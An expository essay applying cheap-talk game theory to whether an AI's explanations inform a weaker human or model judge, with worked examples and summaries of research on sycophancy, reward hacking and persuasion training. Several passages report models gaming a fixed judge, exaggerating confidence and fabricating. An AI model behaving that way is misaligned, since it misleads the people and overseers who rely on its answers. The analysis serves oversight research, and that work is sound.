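# Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure when a more capable AI explains its answers to a judge

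## The judge, the model and the value of an explanation

Strategic communication is the branch of economics that studies what a person can learn from someone who knows more and has a stake in the outcome. A used-car dealer, for example, knows the car better than the buyer, who must decide how far to trust the dealer's description. Two results from the early 1980s are still central to the field. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that claims the listener can't check convey less as the two parties' interests diverge. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed that when evidence is impossible to fake, even a party who would rather hide the truth can be led to reveal it.

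Language models present a new case. A person, or an automated system built on a weaker model, asks a stronger model a question and gets an answer with an explanation. The stronger model wrote both, and its training may have rewarded it for convincing readers as well as for being right. When does the explanation give the reader any evidence about whether the answer is correct?

### The game

The *sender* is the informed party, here the AI model, which sends an answer with an explanation. The *judge* is a less informed person or weaker model that reads this message and decides whether to accept or reject the answer. The answer is either correct or wrong, and the AI model has some private information about which. The judge's payoff depends on the decision and on whether the answer was correct.

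Before reading the explanation, the judge holds a *prior*: a probability that the answer is correct, based perhaps on the model's record with similar questions. After reading it, the judge holds a *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects the two. If the prior is p, and an explanation of a certain kind turns up with probability a when the answer is correct and with probability b when it is wrong, then

posterior = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

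The ratio of a to b determines how much an explanation changes the judge's belief. A detailed derivation gives the judge no evidence that the answer is right if the model would have written an equally detailed one for a wrong answer. The judge cannot determine a and b from a single explanation, because they describe how the model behaves across many questions.

In a numerical example, the judge gains 1 by accepting a correct answer, loses 4 by accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 by rejecting. The prior probability that the answer is correct is 0.7. If the judge thinks the answer is correct with probability q, the expected gain from accepting is q − 4(1 − q), or 5q − 4, which is negative until q reaches 0.8. On the prior alone, accepting would lose 0.5 on average, so the judge rejects and gets 0, which is a poor result given that the model is right 70% of the time.

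The *value of information* is the judge's expected payoff with the message minus the expected payoff without it. A judge who knew whether each answer was correct would accept the 70% that were correct, reject the rest and earn 0.7, so no explanation can be worth more than 0.7 here.

Most explanations would be worth less. Suppose the judge sorts them into convincing and unconvincing, and that 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones come with a convincing explanation. After a convincing explanation, the probability that the answer is correct is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.09) = 0.875, so the judge accepts. The value is 0.63 − 4 × 0.09 = 0.27. If a and b are the shares of correct and wrong answers that come with a convincing explanation, the value is 0.7a − 1.2b, or zero if that is negative. A convincing explanation must therefore be more than about 1.71 times as likely with a correct answer as with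 a wrong one to have any value. An explanation that raises the judge's probability from 0.7 to 0.78 carries information, but the judge rejects either way and gains nothing.

Information never has negative value for a judge who applies Bayes' rule correctly, since the judge can always ignore the message. Real judges don't have this guarantee. A judge who finds every explanation convincing accepts every answer and loses 0.5 per question, which is worse than reading no explanations.

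### Cheap talk and verifiable evidence

*Cheap talk* is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending, that binds nobody and that cannot be verified. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark of honesty in language models, uses a similar definition. For example, a model might add, "I checked every step twice and I am 95% sure." It can write this sentence just as easily whether or not it checked anything.

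*Verifiable evidence* is a message that the sender can produce only if what it shows is true. The cleanest example is a formal mathematical proof that passes a proof checker, a program that tests each step against the rules of logic. A model that badly wants the judge to accept a false theorem still cannot get a proof of it past a sound checker. (The judge does have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they asked about.)

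In the notation above, the checker fixes b at zero, so a passing proof raises the posterior to 1 whatever the prior was. If the model can find proofs for 60% of its correct answers, the evidence is worth 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to the judge. With cheap talk, the sender's behaviour alone sets both a and b, so their values depend on the sender's goals.

### What a trained model is after

This analysis applies even if a model has no desires in the human sense. Its "interests" are whatever its training has reinforced, and training favours whatever the judge rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia formalise this for models tuned on human preferences in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). In their idealised version, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward responses, and then rescales the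 probabilities to sum to one. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(βr) across the original model's responses. If raters tend to reward agreement with a user's false belief, the trained model will agree with false beliefs more often, even though nobody asked it to.

The same drift appears in experiments where the reward comes from persuasion itself. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker, fixed model as the judge and only source of reward. As training continued, the reward kept rising while the trained model's accuracy fell from its peak, and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for shifting a reader's beliefs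 substantially increased misaligned behaviour. Some of that behaviour was fabrication, which the paper traces to both hallucination and deception.

A sender is *misaligned* if it wants the judge to act differently from how the judge would act if fully informed. A model that gains whenever the judge accepts its answer is misaligned only when that answer is wrong. On the other 70% of questions in the example, a fully informed judge would accept too, but the actual judge does not know which questions those are.

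### Why equilibrium might describe the result

Economists predict behaviour in such games by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies and beliefs in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Every cheap-talk game has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which messages carry no information and the judge ignores them. In the running example, the model writes the same sort of explanation for right and wrong answers, so the posterior stays at 0.7 and the judge rejects. The model cannot gain by writing differently, because the judge ignores the explanation, and the judge cannot gain by using an explanation that carries no information.

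Cheap talk can also have equilibria that are better than the one in which messages carry no information. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a minimal case. A sender sees whether the world is in state A or B, each equally likely, and both players earn 1 if the receiver's action matches the state. If the receiver guesses, they each earn 0.5 on average. If the sender uses a different symbol for each state and the receiver acts on it, they each earn 1, so communication is worth 0.5 to each player and neither has a reason to deviate. This result depends on the players having the same payoff.

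The case for applying equilibrium analysis to trained models is that training is a search for profitable deviations, and it tends to find changes in how the model explains its answers that would earn more reward. Garrido-Merchán concludes that if an informative way of communicating is not an equilibrium, it "will not survive training."

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied a sender that learns by trial and reward in Crawford and Sobel's game. They proved that if the sender's behaviour settles, it settles close to an equilibrium. With shared interests, the sender moved away from babbling and, in simulations, captured at least 98% of the benefit that full disclosure would give. But they also proved that its behaviour does not settle on any equilibrium once interests differ by more than a small threshold. In their simulations of this case, the sender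 kept exaggerating and the meaning of its messages kept shifting, yet both players did better than in the best equilibrium.

So no fixed informative code survived, but the sender still conveyed a good deal of information. However, the result depends on the generous assumption that the receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and responds to it perfectly. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment never adapted, and the model learned to exploit it. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver who lags behind the sender would learn less. Their sender was also a simple algorithm that kept a table of payoff estimates, which is very different from a language model.

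Equilibrium predictions also call for caution because, as *Truthful AI Advisors* points out, an off-the-shelf language model was not trained in the game where a researcher later places it, so nothing has pushed it towards that game's equilibrium. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites several experiments in which human senders revealed more than equilibrium allows. Equilibrium is best read as describing where sustained pressure leads if both sides adapt.

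### The limit set by what the model knows

The model composes its explanation from the information it has, so even an honest explanation cannot contain more information about whether the answer is correct than the model does. If the model has no information about whether its answer is right, an honest explanation leaves the judge at 0.7.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answer more than 7,000 trivia questions and then label each answer correct or incorrect. It labeled 98% of its correct answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. With these rates, a "correct" label in the running example raises the judge's probability that the answer is right from 0.7 to only 0.77. The judge still rejects the answer, so the self-check has no value. A judge who trusted it anyway would lose 0.13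 per question. This result depends on the prior. Gemma's actual accuracy on these questions was 75.5%, and with that as the prior, a "correct" label raises the probability to about 0.82, just enough for the judge to accept.

The model may have more information than its stated verdict conveys. Kumaran and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on Gemma's internal activations. The classifier was much better than Gemma's stated confidence at predicting which wrong answers Gemma would go on to endorse. They conclude that the stated confidence is a lossy summary of a richer internal signal.

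Some of the information in a model's internal states about whether its answer will be correct can also be found in another model's states. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers that read a model's own states with classifiers that read another model's states on the same question. On factual questions where the two models differed in correctness, using a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% in predicting whether it would be right. In mathematics, it gave no advantage. The models were mostly small and similar in size, so the finding does not rule out a large advantage for a strong model over a weak judge. It suggests that in mathematics such an advantage would come mostly from greater mathematical ability, rather than from privileged self-knowledge.

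What the model "knows" here means the information it contains, which can exceed what it would report believing. A model can write down a proof that it has little confidence in, and a checker can then confirm it, leaving the judge more confident than the model was. The information in the model still limits the explanation, because the model had produced the proof and an ideal reasoner looking inside the model would have recognised it as valid.

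### Two ways an explanation can help

This points to an ambiguity in the idea of an informative explanation, which Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) analyse using decision theory in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They measure an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. Their benchmark is an ideal agent who knows how every signal relates to the truth and always picks the best action. They prove that if the explanation is computed from the input and the model's prediction, and the agent already has both, the explanation does not improve the ideal agent's performance because it adds no new information.

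An explanation can therefore *add information* about correctness that the judge did not have, as when a model reports the result of a test it ran on code the judge cannot run, or it can help a judge of limited ability *use information already available*. Mathematics is the extreme case of using available information. The problem statement already determines the answer, so a proof would add nothing for an unlimited reasoner, but an actual judge may rely on it entirely to learn whether the answer is correct. The prior of 0.7 in the running example can represent either missing information or a limited ability to use it, and the arithmetic is the same.

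Guo and colleagues describe two ways a reader's limited ability can make the second kind of help possible. Some readers get only a blurred version of the input, and an explanation may make it easier for them to learn what it contains. Others have sound beliefs but act on them unreliably, and an explanation may help them estimate whether the model's prediction is right. In both cases, the potential gain depends on what the reader already gets without help.

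Their re-analysis of two earlier experiments with people supports this. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly on their own. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the AI's prediction raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. In the other, participants judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Most of the explanations in that experiment added little information beyond what the participants' own judgments already captured, and the effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points. In the hotel study, however, highlighting *random* words also raised accuracy, by 7 points. Random highlights contain no information about a review, so some of the benefit in that study probably had another source, perhaps closer reading.

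Guo and colleagues use their framework to dispute the view that explanations must be verifiable to help. Their point is fair for the explanations they study, because those come from fixed procedures with no stake in the decision, and a reader can learn over time how reliable they are. But training pressure can shift a sender's way of explaining towards whatever gets accepted, which changes the relationship between explanation and truth that the reader has learned. Verifiability then matters because it limits what the sender can do to b, a reason that lies outside their framework.

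They also consider a reader who doesn't know how the inputs or the model's predictions relate to the truth. Such a reader has no basis for evaluating the explanation, so it would have to include direct information about correctness, such as the probability that the answer is right. A judge facing a far more capable model may be close to this position, and a probability that the model merely states is cheap talk.

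## Unverifiable claims when the model's interests differ by a known amount

A probability that the model states without proof can still inform the judge, but how much depends on how far the model's interests differ from the judge's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) derives the limit on how much information can be conveyed when the judge knows the size of that difference. Its main theorem is correct, but the proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

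### A model that gains from slightly too much confidence

Let x be the probability that the answer is correct, given everything the model has to go on. The judge doesn't know x and, before reading the message, treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. (The average is then 0.5, rather than the 0.7 of the running example.) The model sends a message, and the judge forms an estimate y of x. The payoffs are

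judge: −(y − x)²

model: −(y − x − b)².

The judge does best when y = x, and the model does best when y = x + b. The *bias*, b, is therefore the amount of overconfidence that the model wants to induce, and both sides know it. (In the previous section, b stood for the share of wrong answers that come with a convincing explanation. From here on it means the bias.)

A simple reward scheme produces exactly these payoffs. The judge's estimate y earns a score of −(y − c)² once the truth is known, where c is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Forecasters use this rule, the Brier score, because its expected value is highest when y equals x. The model receives the same score, which rewards it for the judge's accuracy, plus a bonus of 2b per unit of the judge's confidence, or 2by in total. Completing the square shows that the model's expected reward is −(y − x − b)² plus terms that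 don't depend on y. A bonus of 0.24 per unit of confidence therefore gives a bias of 0.12.

### Why only intervals survive

If b is 0.12 and the judge takes every stated probability at face value, a model with x = 0.5 states 0.62. If the judge anticipates this and subtracts 0.12, the model does better by stating 0.74, and if the judge subtracts 0.24, it does better by stating 0.86. Whatever fixed amount the judge subtracts, the model does better by overstating by 0.12 more than that amount, so full revelation is not an equilibrium.

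Coarser claims can be stable. If the model prefers the higher of two estimates the judge might form at some value of x, it also prefers that estimate at every larger value, because its ideal estimate, x + b, rises with x. The values of x that lead to a given estimate therefore form an unbroken interval, and the judge learns only which interval x lies in. Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium of their model has this form.

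To find the intervals, let r, s and t be three neighbouring boundaries, so that one message covers r to s and the next covers s to t. All values of x are equally likely, so the judge's best estimate is the midpoint of the interval: (r + s)/2 after the lower message and (s + t)/2 after the higher one. At x = s, the model must be indifferent between the two messages. If it strictly preferred one of them, it would still prefer that message slightly across the boundary, where it is supposed to send the other. Indifference means that the model's ideal estimate, s + b, lies halfway between the judge's two estimates:

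s + b = (r + 2s + t)/4.

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

t − s = (s − r) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length L, then N intervals have lengths L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on. They must add up to 1, so

N·L + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, or L = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N.

L has to be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is below 1. For two intervals, b must be below 1/4. Once b reaches 1/4, only one interval is possible and the message conveys no information. In the reward scheme above, b reaches 1/4 when the bonus reaches 0.5 per unit of confidence.

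A smaller bias b allows more intervals. The maximum number is roughly 1/√(2b), so doubling it requires reducing the bias to about a quarter of its size.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Range covered by the most confident message | Judge's estimate after that message | Judge's error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 0.87 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.51 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.013 |
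| 0.08 | 3 | 0.35 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 to 1 | 0.63 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.083 |

The intervals widen towards the top, so the judge learns less about x from a more confident message. At a bias of 0.04, the least confident message places x below 0.01, the next places it between 0.01 and 0.18, and the most confident places it between 0.51 and 1.

### The case of b = 0.12

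With b = 0.12, two intervals are possible because 2 × 0.12 × 2 = 0.48 is below 1, but three are not because 2 × 0.12 × 6 = 1.44 is above 1. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, so the model in effect tells the judge only whether x is below or above 0.26. The judge estimates x as 0.13 in the first case and 0.63 in the second.

Neither side gains by deviating. At the boundary, x = 0.26, the model's ideal estimate is 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both 0.13 and 0.63. At x = 0.2, its ideal is 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63. The model therefore admits that its answer is probably wrong, because the only alternative would put the judge's estimate far above that ideal.

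Before the message, the variance of the judge's error is 1/12, or about 0.083. An interval of length ℓ is reported with probability ℓ and leaves a variance of ℓ²/12, so the average variance after the message is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. Cheap talk with only two possible messages therefore removes more than half of the variance.

The model also loses from the coarseness. Its expected loss is the judge's error variance plus b², or 0.0352 + 0.0144 ≈ 0.050. If it could commit to revealing x exactly, it would lose only 0.014. The judge's estimates are correct on average, so the model can't raise the average estimate, and vagueness only adds error that hurts both of them. Crawford and Sobel showed that, before x is known, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. But once the model has seen x, it would gain from exaggerating, and the judge knows this.

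A lower error variance does not guarantee a better decision. Suppose the judge also uses the estimate to accept or reject the answer under the payoffs of the running example, where accepting is better only above 0.8, while the model's payoff still depends only on the estimate. At b = 0.12, even the more confident message raises the judge's estimate only to 0.63, so the judge rejects either way and the message has no value for this decision. The most confident message raises the estimate above 0.8 only if b is below 0.025. At b = 0.01, the messages are worth 0.090 to this judge, compared with 0.1 for learning x exactly, so a small bias does little harm.

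### Longer messages and babbling

The derivation depends only on the estimates that the messages lead to. Two messages that lead to the same estimate are equivalent, even if one is a single word and the other is a ten-page explanation. If they lead to different estimates, the model sends the one that leads to the estimate it prefers.

For example, suppose the judge tries to add a third level at b = 0.12 by treating a full step-by-step derivation as a sign that x is above 0.63. The judge's three estimates are then 0.13, 0.445 and 0.815. A model with x = 0.55 has an ideal estimate of 0.67, which is closer to 0.815 than to 0.445, so it writes the full derivation too, as does every model with x above 0.51. The judge lowers the estimates to match, so models with still lower values of x also write the full derivation. The same thing happens at the lower boundary. If the two sides keep taking turns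 to adjust, by the fourth round the model never sends the least confident message. The boundary between the two remaining messages then gradually returns to 0.26.

This argument assumes that a detailed derivation is equally easy to write at every x. If a derivation were harder to write for a wrong answer, its length could carry information, but the message would no longer be pure cheap talk.

Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, which here is the case of a single interval. This game also has an equilibrium for each larger number of intervals up to the maximum, so the formula gives only an upper limit on what the judge can learn. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) add that babbling is the only equilibrium in some games, such as those where the two players' interests are directly opposed.

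### What language models do when given this game

*Truthful AI Advisors* tests the prediction on eight language models. Each prompt gave the model a value of x to six decimal places, the bias, and the model's own goal in the game, and asked for one short message to the receiver. The researchers used five biases from 0 to 0.12 and 200 values of x. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximise its own payoff, and some stressed honesty. Including later additions, the experiment collected 39,569 messages. Because the prompts gave x exactly, the results may not apply to how models report confidence in their own answers.

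The researchers measured how much the messages revealed with *normalized mutual information*, the share of the uncertainty about x that the message removes, computed by dividing the range of x into 20 equal bins. It is 0 for babbling and 1 for full revelation. Under the three basic prompt types, the messages revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. The average was 0.96 at a bias of 0.01, compared with 0.53 in the best equilibrium, and 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18. These averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. As theory predicts, the messages revealed less as the bias grew, but the decline was shallow. Telling the models to maximise their payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

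The models mostly stated x + b. When the researchers regressed the stated number on the true one, the slope was indistinguishable from 1 and the intercept equalled the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of x + b. The models took only the first step of the escalation described earlier, in which a model with x = 0.5 states 0.62. A judge who knows the bias can subtract it and recover x almost exactly.

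Even a naive judge would do fairly well against these models. At b = 0.12, a judge who believes the report x + b has a squared error of 0.0144, less than half the 0.035 in the best equilibrium.

### Whether the models could have been vaguer

The models might have over-revealed because they couldn't work out the equilibrium. To check this, the researchers told them how many intervals it has. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often named an interval that was part of the exact equilibrium and contained x. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84–99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20–64%. The other four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B) almost never did.

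It's less clear that the reasoning models derived the intervals. In another test, the researchers gave them a number of intervals that was too large for any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored this number and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9–35% of its messages, but no other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 used the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9". The formula is standard and probably appears in the models' training data, so some may have recalled it. Still, the reasoning models could produce the vaguer messages when told the number of intervals, and none adopted the equilibrium unprompted.

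The test with the correct number also revealed an error in the researchers' method. The program they had chosen in advance estimated x by applying a single linear formula to the first number in each message. This worked when the messages were bare numbers. Once the models started naming intervals, the program read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and applied the same formula to both. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval partition in 80% of its messages, but the program classified it as using only two intervals and gave it an information score of 0.17. After the researchers wrote a separate rule for each message format, the score rose to 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53.

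Checking the raw text directly for correct intervals, with no fitted program in between, revealed the problem. An alternative program that represented each message by its general meaning made the opposite error. It couldn't recover the value of a number, and it made nearly full revelation look like babbling. A weak judge could make similar mistakes, since the information in a message is useful only to a judge who can interpret it.

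### Why the benchmark doesn't show that the models are honest

The most important caveat in *Truthful AI Advisors* is that the models would not have gained by being vague. The receiver was a program fitted to each model's own messages. If a model consistently stated x + b, the program learned to subtract b, and it would have learned to subtract 2b just as easily. Against such a receiver, a model that reveals everything has a loss of b², or 0.0144 at a bias of 0.12, while one that uses the equilibrium intervals has a loss of 0.050. When the researchers told the models the number of intervals, the models' own losses rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

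The fitted receiver in effect gives the model the commitment it lacks in Crawford and Sobel's game. In that game, the judge settles on a way of reading messages, and the model can gain by exploiting it in a single case. The program in this experiment worked out what a model's messages meant only after processing the whole pattern of them. An honest model and a purely self-interested model that understood the set-up well would both have revealed x, so the experiment can't show what either would do when it could gain by being vague. The researchers say they would test that next.

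The models also had not been trained in this game, a limitation noted in the previous section. Adding b shows that the stated payoffs had some influence, but a model trained on those payoffs would have had many chances to discover that adding more than b works better against a judge who subtracts b.

### Senders that learn inside the game

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated a sender and a receiver learning to play Crawford and Sobel's game by trial and error. Each was a simple algorithm that kept a table of how well each choice had worked and gradually stopped experimenting. The game had six possible states, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and six possible messages. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5.

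In most simulations, the pair settled into an equilibrium. The sender revealed less as the bias grew, and above a bias of 0.3 babbling was the only equilibrium. The limit is 0.3 rather than 0.25 because there are only six states. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the pair reached either the most or the second most informative equilibrium, and letting the algorithms experiment for longer brought them closer to the most informative one. With biases below 0.1, they often fell well short of full revelation, even though it was still an equilibrium.

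Condorelli and Furlan also tested whether having more messages available helps. Raising the number from six to nine slowed learning but made no real difference to the outcome, because the sender learned not to use the extra messages. Cutting the number to three could rule out the more informative equilibria. This matches the theory, in which a judge needs enough distinct messages to tell the intervals apart but gains nothing from having more.

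These learners revealed about as much as theory allows, or a little less, whereas the prompted language models revealed several times more at the larger biases. The obvious difference is that the learners were trained inside the game. But they were also tiny algorithms that started with no language, while the language models had already been trained on human text and trained to be helpful. The simulations can't show how quickly reward would erode the habits left by that earlier training.

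The previous section described Calvano and colleagues' study of a learning sender whose behaviour never settles when its interests differ from the receiver's. They attribute this to the sender's experiments. Over much of the range of states, the sender learns to copy the message it uses at a slightly higher state, so the meaning of every message drifts downwards. Eventually the sender uses the message that once marked the lowest state only when it experiments at random. The receiver knows this, so it treats that message as uninformative and picks an action near the average. This makes the message attractive to the sender at states in the middle of the range. The sender adopts it there, and the cycle begins again. At the top of the range, the sender uses the same message for many states, much as in Crawford and Sobel's equilibria.

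The two studies differ in ways that may explain their different results. Calvano and colleagues' receiver always knows the sender's current strategy, and their sender never stops experimenting. In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, the receiver has to learn, and experimentation dies out, so behaviour can stop changing. Neither setup closely matches a deployed language model and its users. A company might retrain its model every few months, and its users adjust in between at very different speeds.

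Neither study covers a judge that stays fixed while the model learns, which was the setup in Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a trained language model. If a fixed judge takes every stated probability at face value, a sender with Crawford and Sobel's payoffs has no reason to state more than x + b, and anyone who knows b can recover x from its claims. Kenton and colleagues' model, whose reward came from the judge's approval, did not stop at a small, constant exaggeration.

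### People also reveal more than theory predicts

Human senders also reveal more than theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had students at UCLA play a version of the game for money. The sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the number, and the sender earned most if the action exceeded the number by a fixed amount, d. At d = 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, but the correlation between the true number and the message was 0.39. At d = 2, the correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.50 in the most informative equilibrium. The correlation fell steadily as d grew, as theory predicts.

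The extra information did not make the receivers better off. At d = 4, they earned an average of 65.8 points per round, less than the 71.6 they would have earned by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. The senders earned about 7 points more than in equilibrium. The messages did contain usable information, since the true number averaged 3.25 when the message was "5", for instance. But many receivers trusted the messages too much, and they did not clearly improve over as many as 31 rounds. This is the risk raised in the previous section, that a message can leave a judge worse off even though a perfect reasoner would benefit from it.

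At d = 1.2 and d = 2, the messages were more informative than in equilibrium, but the receivers' actions tracked the truth less closely. Condorelli and Furlan describe the experimental results as slight *under*-communication, which fits the receivers' actions better than the senders' messages.

Cai and Wang explain the pattern by differences in how many steps ahead people reason. Some senders always tell the truth, and some receivers always believe them. Senders who think one step further name the action they would like, which is the true number plus d, and receivers who anticipate this subtract d. The language models in *Truthful AI Advisors* behaved like the senders who add d, so their over-revelation could come from a little strategic reasoning rather than a commitment to honesty.

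Senders in Cai and Wang's experiment sent numbers, but a model explains its answers in free text. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, suspected that over-revelation occurred because senders had to name a precise number, which makes it awkward to be vague. They had 74 people play a game in which some senders chose a number on a slider and others typed whatever they liked. The hidden number ran from −100 to 100, and the sender wanted an action either 40 or 80 higher. On the 0-to-1 scale, those are biases of 0.2 and 0.4, so the most informative equilibrium has two intervals under the smaller bias and one under the larger.

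The correlation between the hidden number and the receiver's action was higher with free text (0.64) than with numbers (0.47), the opposite of what the experimenters expected. Most of the benefit went to the senders. With the larger bias, text raised a sender's average payoff by about $1.16 and a receiver's by $0.14, and the receiver's gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The experiment was small, with only three sessions for each kind of message. The claim that richer messages can't help holds only in equilibrium, and these players were not in equilibrium with either kind of message, so the result doesn't refute it.

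### When the theory applies

Crawford and Sobel's ceiling on how much a sender can convey poorly predicts what a language model will write when it first reads a description of the game. The ceiling becomes more relevant when the model's reward depends on the judge's beliefs, the judge considers the model's incentives when reading its claims, and both have had time to adapt. Even then, as Calvano and colleagues' simulations show, a sender that keeps experimenting may convey more than the ceiling for as long as the receiver adapts quickly enough.

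If nobody has trained a model on a judge's reactions, records of its past accuracy are probably a better guide for that judge than game theory. If past answers with a stated probability of 0.82 were correct 70% of the time, the judge can read 0.82 as 0.70. This correction can fail if a developer later trains the model on the judge's corrected estimates. If the bias is 0.12 and the judge subtracts 0.12, training would tend to favour a report of x + 0.24, and the old records would no longer describe the model. If the model began using fewer distinct confidence levels, especially at the top of the scale, that would be one sign that its claims were becoming coarser as the theory describes.

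The theory also assumes that the judge knows b, which many judges won't, and that the model benefits from only a limited amount of overconfidence. At b = 0.12, a model with x = 0.2 reports its doubt because an estimate of 0.63 would be too far above the one that benefits it most. A model that gains whenever the judge accepts its answer has no such reason to report doubt.

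## Unverifiable justifications from a model that only wants its answer accepted

Suppose the model gets a payoff of 1 if the judge accepts its answer and 0 if the judge rejects it, whether or not the answer is correct. Training can come close to this payoff if the reward depends on a user's approval, a sale or a merged code change. In Crawford and Sobel's game, messages can still be useful when the bias is small, but here nothing the model says without proof about a single answer helps the judge.

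In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Farrell and Rabin describe a company that wants to put a worker, Sally, in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding job if it is low. Sally knows her ability, but she wants the demanding job either way because it pays more. If the company believed claims of high ability, she would make one even if her ability were low. Farrell and Rabin call a claim *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A model that only wants its answer accepted wants the judge to believe "My answer is correct" whether or not it is true, so the claim is not self-signaling.

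### Why no message can change the decision

Let α(m) be the probability that the judge accepts the answer after reading message m. In equilibrium, the model predicts these probabilities correctly. If one message led to a higher α than another, the model would never send the worse one, because its payoff from acceptance is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. So every message the model sends must lead to the same probability of acceptance. Economists call a sender's motives *transparent* when its payoff doesn't depend on the truth. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) gives the general rule that such a sender must expect the same payoff in every state and from every message it sends.

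It follows that the judge gains nothing by reading the explanation, because for any α, some fixed decision has the same expected payoff. If α is 1 after every message, the judge always accepts, and could do that without reading. If α is 0, the judge could likewise reject without reading. If α is strictly between 0 and 1, the judge is choosing at random, which makes sense only if accepting and rejecting have the same expected payoff after every message, so always rejecting would do just as well.

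As in Crawford and Sobel's game, this proof does not depend on the length or quality of the explanation, as long as the model could have sent the same text with a wrong answer.

In the running example, the judge accepts an answer only if the probability that it is correct is at least 0.8, and the prior is 0.7. The judge can't accept after every message, because the posteriors would all have to be at least 0.8 while averaging 0.7. So the judge rejects every answer and earns 0. The model is also worse off than if it could be honest and have the judge know it, because the judge would then accept 70% of its answers. With a prior of 0.9, the judge would accept everything and earn 0.5, compared with 0.9 for a judge who knew which answers were correct. In both cases the judge decides based on the model's track record, and the explanation has no effect.

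### Beliefs can still move

The proof concerns the judge's decisions, and the judge's beliefs may still differ from one message to another. Suppose the model writes a confident explanation for 80% of its answers and a hedged one for the rest, and the judge's posterior is 0.75 after a confident explanation and 0.5 after a hedged one. The weighted average of these posteriors must equal the prior, which is 0.7. The judge rejects in both cases, so the model has no reason to prefer either style, and this is an equilibrium.

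*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2017) proves that if the receiver has only two actions, a sender with transparent motives can never do better with cheap talk than with silence. But every such game has an equilibrium in which messages carry some information, except when there are two states of the world and the receiver is exactly indifferent before hearing anything. In the running example, that exception would be a prior of exactly 0.8, where any message that moved the judge's belief would also change the decision.

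This leftover information survives only while the model has nothing to gain by hiding it. A public model talks to many judges, some of whom will accept an answer at a belief of 0.7 and others only at 0.95. A posterior of 0.75 then gets more acceptances than a posterior of 0.5, so the model would write the confident explanation every time. If every increase in belief gets at least a few more acceptances, all messages must leave judges with the same belief, and even the harmless information disappears.

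### When lying has a cost

So far, each message has carried the same penalty whether the model's answer is right or wrong. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, drops this assumption in Crawford and Sobel's setting. He subtracts k·C from the sender's payoff, where C grows at an increasing rate with the gap between the claim and the truth, and k sets the overall size of lying costs. Kartik mentions that these costs could come from penalties after a later audit, the effort of falsifying information, or the aversion to lying that some experiments have found in people. Honesty training could have a similar effect on a model. If it penalised false statements heavily enough, the model would avoid some of them even when they would get its answer accepted.

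Suppose the model receives a penalty of k for a false claim, while acceptance is still worth 1. If k is above 1, a model with a wrong answer won't lie to get it accepted, so the judge can believe the claim "this answer is correct" and get the full 0.7.

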